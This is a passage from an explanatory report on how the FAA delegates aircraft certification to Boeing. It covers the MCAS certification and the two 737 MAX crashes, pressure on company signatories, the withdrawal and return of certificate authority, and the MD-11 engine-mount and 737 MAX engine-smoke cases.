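MCAS was part of that shift. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA at first reserved the right to review it but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office supervised the company and was responsible for approving the aircraft. Before delegating the approval of MCAS, its staff needed to know whether the system had changed since they first planned to review it, and by late 2016 it had.

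Because Boeing sought an amended certificate, the FAA concentrated on what was new and what the changes affected. The special committee asked a range of experts whether applying for a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they consistently said no. Their answers are weaker evidence than an investigation would have produced, because the committee described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault. The committee concluded that the FAA should look harder at how a changed part interacts with the rest of an aircraft, and at how changes accumulate over the years. This criticism applies well to MCAS, because the problem was in the connection between new software and an existing sensor.

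### What the FAA's engineers knew

The Transportation Department's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification in June 2020 (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the timeline showed that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose.

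Courthouse News reported that Boeing had told FAA staff involved in flight tests about the changes, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft said they were unaware of them. MCAS was also "not an area of emphasis" during certification, according to the inspector general's report, as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

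The FAA's certification engineers did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several told the inspector general that this was the first time they had received a full explanation of how it worked, The Columbian reported. KNKT estimated that about 250 MAX aircraft were in service at the time of the crash, and they were flying under a certificate that the engineers' office had approved.

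In a second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process had still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first accident.

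Foreign authorities had less time to find the problem. In April 2017, Indonesian officials spent ten days at Boeing's plant near Seattle to validate the FAA's certificate, alongside teams from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. MCAS came up in a general briefing on the aircraft. The Indonesians then raised nine additional requirements, including one for bilingual signs, but none concerned MCAS.

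### Pilot training and the manuals

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Its staff work separately from the engineers who certify the design, so Boeing had to keep both informed. FAA personnel who approved the MAX's pilot training also told the inspector general that they had not known about the revision to MCAS, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors later brought a fraud charge over what Boeing told the group.

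The group's decision also affected what the pilots' manual said. In March 2016, the same month it decided to increase the stabiliser movement, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

There was a case for leaving MCAS out. Pilots have a lot to remember, and US rules on operating procedures exclude material outside the crew's control. Boeing also believed that a pilot did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving, since the runaway procedure would stop it whatever the cause.

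That reasoning depended on the fault looking like a runaway, with a continuous nose-down movement that Boeing expected crews to recognise. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and could start again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed. The stick shaker was also going and the airspeed displays disagreed, so a crew had several other procedures to choose from. KNKT found that pilots moving to the MAX did not practise the runaway procedure again, and that nothing in the cockpit directly connected the movement with that procedure. The training group needed to ask whether a crew who had never heard of MCAS could pick out the right procedure in time.

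### The flight before the accident

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after repeated faults in the captain's displays. The new sensor, which a company in Florida had repaired, read about 21 degrees too high and led to the aircraft's first MCAS failure. An installation test should have revealed the error. The engineer did not record the test values, and the photographs he later gave investigators as proof showed a different aircraft.

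The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening and continued until it landed about 96 minutes later. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The first officer, who was flying, said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost at once, so the captain switched the trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

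On Boeing's assumptions, the crew should have recognised the fault in seconds, but they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing displays but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the most useful clues. KNKT listed the incomplete report among nine factors that contributed to the accident. Its chairman said that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash, according to ANTARA's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*.

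### How the accidents departed from the assumptions

The next morning, the captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, well within the expected time. But he did not use the trim switches until the movement had finished, ten seconds after it began. KNKT found this understandable, because he was responding to the weight of the column, which he had already countered by pulling. Boeing had expected pilots to pull and then promptly trim.

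MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer searched for a checklist. Neither recognised the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming, and the first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), above the certification limit of 75 pounds (34 kg) for brief use of both hands, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

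By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had more information. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered a change to the MAX flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading. It told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after flight 302 took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After MCAS moved it a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They found that manual trim was not working, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned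 the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610, 29 October | Ethiopian 302, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor reading compared with right | About 21 degrees higher | About 21 degrees higher | 59 degrees higher |
| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cutout switches | Used after nearly four minutes | Not used | Used, then apparently turned back on |
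| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

The three crews each responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched the assumptions behind the "major" classification. Boeing had told investigators that pilots could counter a false activation with the column alone, and that the cutout switches were available but not required. KNKT rejected this because the column was no longer enough once MCAS had activated repeatedly and the crew had not fully trimmed out each movement. Pilots could still have recovered with long, complete trim inputs, but only if they realised they needed them.

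The Ethiopian flight is harder to explain as a failure to recognise the problem. The crew used the switches within minutes of take-off, as Boeing had expected a crew to do, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Cutting the power stopped the stabiliser moving without returning it to its earlier position. Turning the power back on went against the FAA's instruction, but it also restored the electric trim the crew needed to raise the nose.

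### What the redesign changed

The MAX fleet stayed grounded for 20 months, until the FAA approved changes to the design and pilot training in November 2020, the Congressional Research Service reported. Boeing had described the main software changes a year earlier. MCAS now turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome its movement with the control column.

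Each change reduces the original assessment's reliance on the crew. A single faulty sensor should no longer activate MCAS. If both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS would make only one limited movement, so a slow or incomplete response from the pilots would not lead to a loss of control. Boeing had assumed in 2012 that pilots could counter MCAS with the control column alone, and the new limit is meant to make that true. With only two sensors, however, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is correct. MCAS then stays off, and the pilots fly without its help.

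Boeing also revised its manuals and training so that pilots would know about the system. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the approval of the redesign, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, the FAA's check on Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilot reactions was not fully independent either.

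The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. In these, it asked the FAA to update its rule for changed aircraft to address new technology in old designs, and to set firmer procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, including written records of the group's approvals and of what its pilots test in flight.

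## Overseeing the delegate: pressure on signatories, withdrawal and return of authority

Boeing's classification of MCAS depended on an assumption that FAA guidance allowed, so a signatory could accept the classification without pressure from anyone. Undue pressure is a different problem, in which the signatory has seen that something is wrong and someone in the company wants the signature anyway.

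According to the FAA (2025), a Boeing employee pressed a member of the company's ODA unit, which acts for the agency, to sign off a 737 MAX in late 2023 or early 2024 so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The employee was outside the unit, and the member had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this pressure and for hundreds of quality violations at the factories of Boeing and a supplier. Two weeks later, it announced that Boeing could again issue some of the certificates that the agency had reserved for its own staff.

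### How pressure reaches a unit member

The airworthiness certificate is the last document Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft. FAA managers therefore think unit members are most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). When Boeing's unit did these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time, which might leave a member too little time to examine it before the delivery date. After the FAA took over the inspections, it made Boeing schedule them.

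The FAA alleged that managers at Boeing's plant in South Carolina pressured staff to inspect an aircraft that was not yet eligible, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). After one unit manager reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion. The FAA (2020) also alleged that for about 20 months, until July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions.

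The FAA found that the South Carolina unit members had still made sure that aircraft conformed before they issued the certificates, so pressure does not always change the result. But a member who resists is more likely to complain than one who gives in, which makes the known cases weak evidence of how often pressure works.

A company can also compromise a signatory through the work it assigns. Richard Kucera, an engineer, led a division of GE Aviation's ODA unit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives his account. While inspecting the GE9X, an engine for the Boeing 777X, on the FAA's behalf, he identified 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve before it could add the engine to its production approval. His supervisor, who was also the unit's lead administrator, later put him on a "coaching plan"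 that mentioned possible dismissal. GE also wanted him to manage the plan for getting another engine through conformity inspections whose results he was responsible for judging.

GE's plan described the matter as poor performance, while Kucera interprets it as a conflict of interest. If he is right, nobody at GE needed to ask him to overlook a fault, because he would have been judging an engine that he was also responsible for getting through on time.

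Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the more than 520 members who took part, 39 per cent, or about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. In their comments, members blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of acting both for the FAA and as Boeing's experts.

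Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That figure measures awareness of the reporting system, not how many people had something to report. The survey recorded perceptions, and some members may have counted ordinary deadlines as undue pressure. Even if half of those who perceived undue pressure were describing ordinary deadlines, about 100 people who signed for the FAA would have had a real complaint.

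The FAA office that oversees Boeing ran its own inquiry, including a survey, between May and July 2021. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that 35 per cent of the survey's respondents raised concerns about undue influence. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the percentages do not establish a trend. The office also interviewed 32 Boeing staff. One described meetings in which an expert from the aircraft programme explained why the signatory's position was flawed and why the signatory could make the finding without involving the FAA. This kind of pressure is hard to police because engineers are supposed to argue about evidence, and the signatory may sometimes be wrong. The FAA office also had few people to investigate it, as its 25 engineers and technical project managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting on the agency's behalf.

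### Reporting lines and access to the FAA

Under FAA rules, a company with an ODA must ensure that its unit members' other duties do not interfere with their work for the agency. In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its unit from its design engineers and business divisions. The next year it set up an ombudsperson programme, which gives members a neutral person to consult about problems at work.

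Members can also report interference directly to the FAA under its September 2022 policy. A year later, the FAA's *N 8100.18* added a second stage of review. The FAA inspectors who oversee the company first decide whether to accept its investigation of an allegation, and an Interference Review Team then makes the final decision. A single team should treat similar cases alike, but the extra stage lengthened the FAA's time limit from 30 days to 75. The agency extended these procedures in 2024. Members who miss their annual ethics training now lose their ODA privileges, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026).

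Congress had ordered an outside review of how well such safeguards worked. An expert panel that included NASA specialists and FAA employees began meeting in March 2023 and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA report *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour.

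Interviews are a good way to learn whether people follow a new reporting line, but the panel's report gives few counts, so it does not show how common each problem was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salary and furloughs. Some engineering members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, because the change had happened only "on paper". A member's company supervisor had authority over the member's pay and career, and also took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA. Members who had raised concerns described changes in their managers' behaviour and new assignments they had not asked for.

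Stricter rules against interference also made some unit members and designers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, since a heated technical argument could look like interference. These conversations are one of the main benefits of employing signatories inside the company, because a designer who hears an objection early can still change the design cheaply.

Going to the FAA did not always help either. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting them. Some FAA employees also asked unit members for information about suppliers and quality control outside their delegated work, in effect using them as informants. The panel asked the agency to stop both practices. It also suggested considering whether people outside the ODA should still take part in members'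 annual audits. In September 2024 the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Thirty-four allegations of pressure

A right to complain protects signatories less when complaints are resolved slowly. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days. Fifteen of the 34 had remained unresolved for over a year, including two that had been open for more than two years.

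Boeing and the FAA both contributed to the delays. In December 2022 Boeing submitted changes to its procedures manual that did not require it to provide key details about each allegation. The FAA took more than two months to object, and Boeing did not publish an approved version until June 2023. Until then, Boeing had taken almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days, but it still omitted details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations, so inspectors had to request them in writing and wait for a reply.

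These are allegations, and Boeing may have handled some of the cases properly. But members who complained could wait a year or more for the FAA's answer while their managers still decided their pay and assignments. Colleagues who saw this would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### The FAA takes back certificates

The FAA can withdraw one delegated function and leave the rest in place. In November 2019, with the 737 MAX grounded, it decided that only its own staff would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022, after Boeing had found gaps between fuselage sections that exceeded the 0.005-inch limit. Boeing's pauses in 787 deliveries eventually totalled nearly two years. Boeing kept its ODA throughout for other work, including design findings.

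| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2019 | FAA reserves certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 15 February 2022 | FAA reserves certificates for new 787s |
| August 2023 | FAA oversight officials ask to return both powers |
| 5 January 2024 | Door plug blows out of a 737 MAX 9 |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternating weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

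By August 2023, FAA staff had performed more than 900 of these inspections, and officials asked to give the work back. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The DOT Office of Inspector General tested this claim by fitting a straight line to the official's data on 737 inspections. From December 2020 to July 2023, the average number of issues per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the period. If there were no real change, a trend that strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

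The rise undercuts the claim that the data showed improvement, but it does not prove that Boeing was building worse aircraft, since FAA inspectors may have become more thorough. For the 787, the officials had results from only three inspections, too few to show a trend.

The auditors also asked what Boeing had to achieve to regain its authority. The FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them. It referred instead to Boeing's approach to demonstrating stable production and eliminating undue pressure, so Boeing had supplied much of the test for its own reinstatement.

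FAA managers who supported the request told the auditors that Boeing had made changes to protect its signatories, but that nobody could tell whether the changes worked until Boeing employees did final inspections again. This argument has some merit, because the temptation to rush a signatory disappears when the signatory works for the FAA. But the managers did not know about the open investigations into pressure on signatories, even though a reorganisation in March 2023 had put the FAA groups overseeing Boeing under the same reporting structure. They were proposing to return the inspections most exposed to pressure to Boeing without checking what was already known about that pressure.

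### The door plug accident

Senior FAA officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the plane, a 737 MAX 9, about two months earlier.

Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets nearby. A photograph taken after they closed it shows no retaining bolts in three visible positions. All four key bolts were missing, and the accident led to a two-week grounding of the MAX 9 and an FAA limit of 38 new MAX aircraft a month, according to Claims Journal (2025). The NTSB later blamed deficiencies in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits, according to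 Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues*.

Boeing delivered this aircraft when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so final government approval did not prevent the accident. By then, the cabin lining would normally have hidden the place where the bolts should have been, and an inspector with no ties to Boeing could have missed the fault as easily as a Boeing employee. To catch the fault, someone had to watch the workers close the plug, or at least notice that the repair records were incomplete.

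The accident showed that Boeing's production was less stable than the officials had implied in their request. It also weakened the case for keeping FAA inspectors at the final inspection, where they could do little about mistakes already hidden by later work.

### Alternating weeks and full return

The FAA (2025) made much the same case for moving its inspectors when it announced the partial return. It said that fewer final inspections would let its staff observe critical assembly stages, study trends and check that Boeing employees could report safety problems without fear. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks.

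The following July, the FAA (2026) returned the authority in full. The FAA said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing cleared aircraft and the weeks when the FAA did. Boeing had a large commercial interest in the decision. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the decision to Boeing's ability to increase production and deliveries.

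The alternating weeks gave the FAA better evidence than it had in 2023. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories, so the aircraft should have been of similar quality. If Boeing's signatories had been under pressure to overlook faults, they would probably have recorded fewer than the FAA's inspectors did. The arrangement also dealt with the managers' objection that they could not test Boeing's reforms without letting its employees inspect aircraft again.

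However, the comparison has weaknesses. Boeing knew when its own unit was inspecting and that full authority depended on the results, so its managers had an unusually strong reason not to pressure signatories. They may behave differently once nobody is comparing the weeks. The comparison would also be less fair if Boeing could move difficult aircraft from one week to another, and the auditors had found in 2024 that it could change the timing of factory tasks without notice.

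Two groups can also agree because they miss the same faults. If FAA inspectors and Boeing's signatories had examined finished aircraft with missing door plug bolts, they might all have found nothing wrong, and their results would have matched. Agreement shows that one group is about as good as the other at a particular inspection. To learn whether either is good enough, the FAA would need to know what both had missed, for example by looking at faults that airlines found after delivery.

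Rare faults also make the comparison less informative. Suppose Boeing's unit certified 150 aircraft during its weeks, and one aircraft in 300 had a dangerous fault that a pressured signatory might let through. There would be about a 61 per cent chance that none of the 150 had such a fault, in which case the results would not show how the unit would have dealt with one. The FAA did not publish how many aircraft each side inspected or how many problems it found, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

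The number of findings also doesn't show what happens after a signatory makes one. In the case behind the 2025 fine, the unit member correctly judged the aircraft non-compliant and came under pressure afterwards. In a comparison based only on problems found, that inspection would look as good as one by the FAA. Detecting such pressure requires records of who challenged a finding, what changed as a result and whether the member complained.

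The strongest criticism of returning the authority comes from the 2024 audit. The FAA had accepted all 16 of the audit's recommendations, including one to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before the agency returned any delegation. The target date for that recommendation was 30 September 2025, and the alternating weeks began the day before. Neither the FAA's announcement that month nor the one in July 2026 listed any criteria. "Comparable" findings could have been a criterion if the agency had said in advance how close the results had to be.

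The audit also casts doubt on how much the FAA will gain by moving inspectors earlier in production. The agency had carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in three years, against a required minimum of 54, yet serious problems persisted. Inspectors chose what to examine partly based on their own experience, and they rarely worked outside the first shift on weekdays. Of 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classified only three as systemic. They treated one faulty set of work instructions as an isolated problem even though Boeing used it on every aircraft.

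Evidence from the 787 supports the FAA's plan to look earlier, provided that inspectors review the right records. Manufacturers are supposed to examine the first parts from a new production process to confirm that the process can meet the design, and to repeat the check until the parts pass. The DOT Office of Inspector General found records of a successful check for only one of seven fuselage sections, which was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that reviewing these records could have exposed the problem years before Boeing stopped deliveries. The FAA did not require its inspectors to review them, and the manager overseeing 787 production had not known that checks were missing.

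The FAA has promised to fix these weaknesses, but some of its target dates fall well after the return of authority. It gave itself until September 2027 to assess and improve the system inspectors use to record audits, and until March 2028 to train them on the changes. In the meantime, the agency could test Boeing's signatories by inspecting a random sample of the aircraft they approve, as engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the pollution auditors' measurements. In July 2026 the FAA said that inspections and audits of Boeing's production would continue, but it did not say whether they would include such a sample.

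## Deciding whether a known fault is a safety issue

Some faults get past every inspection and are found only once airlines are flying the aircraft, for example when a mechanic finds a broken part. The manufacturer is usually the first to decide whether the fault threatens safety or is merely a nuisance. If it calls the fault a safety issue, the regulator may order every operator to repair it; otherwise, the repair is normally optional.

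### From a mechanic's report to a mandatory repair

When a mechanic finds a defect, the airline's engineers record it and may ask the manufacturer how to repair it. US airlines must also report certain defects to the FAA. Witnesses at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 said that trends in these reports are hard to find because airlines enter part names and codes inconsistently, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the hearing's first day. The manufacturer must separately tell the FAA about some failures, including significant fatigue damage to an aircraft's main structure.

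Boeing sends potential safety issues to an internal review board and reports them to the FAA under a 2005 agreement. An FAA manager testified at the same hearing that Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives, the mandatory orders the FAA issues when it finds an "unsafe condition".

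The manufacturer also chooses how to tell the airlines. It typically uses a service letter for routine information and a service bulletin, or an alert service bulletin, for something more serious. Airlines can generally decline the recommended work unless the FAA makes it mandatory. Their engineers read many of these documents, so they reasonably take the type of document as a sign of how serious the fault is.

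Most faults are not dangerous, and a manufacturer that describes one as minor is often right. In August 2026 Boeing told airlines that new navigation software on some 737 MAX aircraft could briefly leave pilots without automatic vertical guidance after an abandoned landing. Boeing said this was not an immediate safety concern, according to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA investigated and cleared the issue because pilots remain in control when it happens, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*.

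Treating every fault as urgent would also carry risks, because maintenance can damage an aircraft. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Mechanics had damaged the aircraft by using a forklift to reattach the engine. They had removed it to inspect a bearing in its mount, the former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026). The DC-10's successor, the MD-11, had trouble with the same kind of bearing.

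### The MD-11 engine mount

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane climbed about 30 feet and crashed into industrial buildings. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) said in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* that 15 people died, 12 of them on the ground, and 23 were injured.

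The engine hung from the wing on a strut called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, a bolt ran through a steel bearing held inside two metal eyes, or lugs. The bearing's outer ring, or race, had broken in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove on the inside of the ring and had spread through about 75 per cent of the broken surface before the rest gave way, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. A broken race changes how the load falls on the lugs. Both lugs developed fatigue cracks and then snapped, and the engine swung up and over the wing.

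Boeing became responsible for the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. It first heard of a broken bearing race in 2002, according to Aviation Week's account of the hearing.

| Date | What mechanics found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Race broken in half, front lug bent | Boeing advised replacing the parts; investigators found no sign of a safety review |
| August 2007 | Broken race | FedEx told the FAA; Boeing approved the repair, apparently without knowing of the break |
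| September 2007 | Broken race, cracked lug | Boeing's review board decided it was "not a safety issue" |
| Mid-2008 to early 2009 | Three more cases, one with deformed lugs | Boeing added one to the 2007 case and later updated its service letter |
| June 2020 to December 2022 | Three more cases | Nobody reported the last one to Boeing or the FAA |

The NTSB found ten earlier failures. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, so neither had the full record.

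Boeing's board gave the FAA several reasons for its decision in 2007. Its analysis showed that a crack in a lug would barely grow. It also said that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on, and that mechanics would notice a problem because they inspected the joint every 30 months, alternating between a general and a detailed visual inspection.

The board could have compared the crack analysis with the cracked lug that had prompted the review. According to Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, the information that a lug had cracked never reached the review process. She testified that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had.

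A reviewer testing the argument about the second lug should have asked what a broken race would do to both lugs, since they held the same bearing. The bent lug from 2002 was an early sign that the damage could spread. But Boeing no longer has its analysis from that year, and a company witness could not explain why Boeing had sent only some of the cases for safety review.

Inspection was a weaker safeguard than Boeing's figures suggested. AVweb reported that UPS did both visual inspections every 72 months and had last done them on this aircraft in 2021. If the two had alternated every 30 months, as Boeing described to the FAA, a mechanic would have looked at the mount again in about 2024. That check might not have helped, because mechanics were supposed to identify a broken race by its halves sticking out from the lugs, and UPS later argued that a race can break without visibly moving.

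In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to delay the first specialised inspection for hidden cracks in the lugs from 19,900 to 29,260 flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). Boeing relied on a fatigue calculation from the original certification, and the FAA agreed. The lug that cracked in 2007 had flown only 6,058 cycles, less than a third of the old limit. Boeing already had the repair record, so neither it nor the FAA needed a new test to see the discrepancy.

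The design paperwork had made this easier to miss. During development, the pylon's supplier classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Leaving the bearing out was correct if its failure would not damage the lugs. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness at the hearing said the bearing should be in the same class because its failure could apparently weaken the lugs.

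Boeing's judgment also contradicted an older one. Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer that McDonnell Douglas had described failure of the race as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin. Boeing may have had technical reasons to disagree, but a sound review would have recorded them.

### What Boeing told UPS

After the 2007 case, Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove. It recommended the new part to airlines in May 2008, in a service letter rather than a bulletin. Boeing described a single failure in the letter, left out the cracked lug, and wrote that existing inspections were sufficient to detect a broken race. In February 2011 it updated the letter to cover four failures on three aircraft, again without mentioning lug damage, and said that a failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition". Airlines could still fit the old type of bearing as a replacement.

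The NTSB's lead investigator testified that UPS reviewed both letters and decided no further action was required (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect*, 2026). UPS and Boeing gave different explanations for UPS's decision in written submissions that the NTSB released in July 2026.

UPS said it had relied on Boeing's assessment. Boeing had added a closer inspection of the bearing to its maintenance manual, which explains how to do a job, but not to the planning document that airlines use to decide which jobs to schedule. UPS took the omission to mean it needed no new task. Boeing replied that it had recommended enhanced inspections and that airlines are responsible for their own maintenance programmes, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026).

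ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the firm that had inspected the aircraft, gave a third account. One of its executives said UPS had told the firm's mechanics to check for corrosion, but not for signs of bearing failure, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed* (2026). He and UPS both pointed out that Boeing had contradicted itself by calling the existing inspections sufficient while also saying that the bearing inspection should change.

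Boeing is right that an airline has to make its own judgment, and UPS had some evidence of its own, because one of the broken races reported after the 2008 letter was on a UPS aircraft. But Boeing left out the damaged lugs, which would have shown UPS's engineers that a bearing problem could become an engine-mount problem. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

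After the crash, UPS found broken races on three of its 26 MD-11s and retired the whole fleet. In May 2026 the FAA let other operators fly the type again if they fitted new bearings and inspected them more often. Boeing has since developed another version of the bearing, which airlines must replace after 4,000 cycles. Boeing must also now treat similar failures as separate cases, which makes the FAA more likely to notice a pattern.

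The NTSB (2026) has not yet determined the probable cause. At the end of the hearing, Homendy said she hoped to have the final report no later than May 2027.

### Smoke from the 737 MAX's engines

Boeing changed its mind much faster about a fault in the 737 MAX. The plane's LEAP-1B engines, made by CFM International, have a load reduction device meant to limit vibration and further damage when an engine becomes badly unbalanced. In March 2023 a bird broke fan blades in the right engine of a Southwest Airlines flight leaving Havana. The device activated, and hot engine oil got into the air supply and filled the cabin with smoke. The plane landed safely. Boeing's review board decided the event was not a safety concern, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, which summarises a 2026 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

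In December a bird hit the left engine of another Southwest flight as it departed New Orleans, and this time the smoke entered the cockpit. The captain had trouble seeing past the first officer, a few feet away. The crew landed safely, with no reported injuries. In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that this event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, but reversed that decision three days later.

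The Havana flight had already shown that smoke from an engine could get into the air people breathe on board. Boeing's board could have asked what would happen if a bird hit the other engine just after take-off and smoke reached the pilots. FAA accident investigators later studied that situation and reported in October 2024 that smoke from the left engine could cut visibility in the cockpit to five inches within 30 seconds, according to FlightGlobal. If Boeing had classified the first event by the worst that could plausibly have happened, instead of by its harmless outcome, it could have warned pilots before the second one.

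Even after Boeing changed the classification, FAA staff disagreed about how urgent the problem was. The investigators wanted an emergency directive changing take-off procedures so that air from the engines could not carry smoke into the cockpit at low altitude. The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, which decides on such directives, met on 26 November 2024 and declined. It preferred a software change that would automatically close a valve between a damaged engine and the air supply. According to FODNews (2026), the board worried that an unusual take-off procedure would give pilots more to do at one of the busiest moments of a flight and might create new risks.

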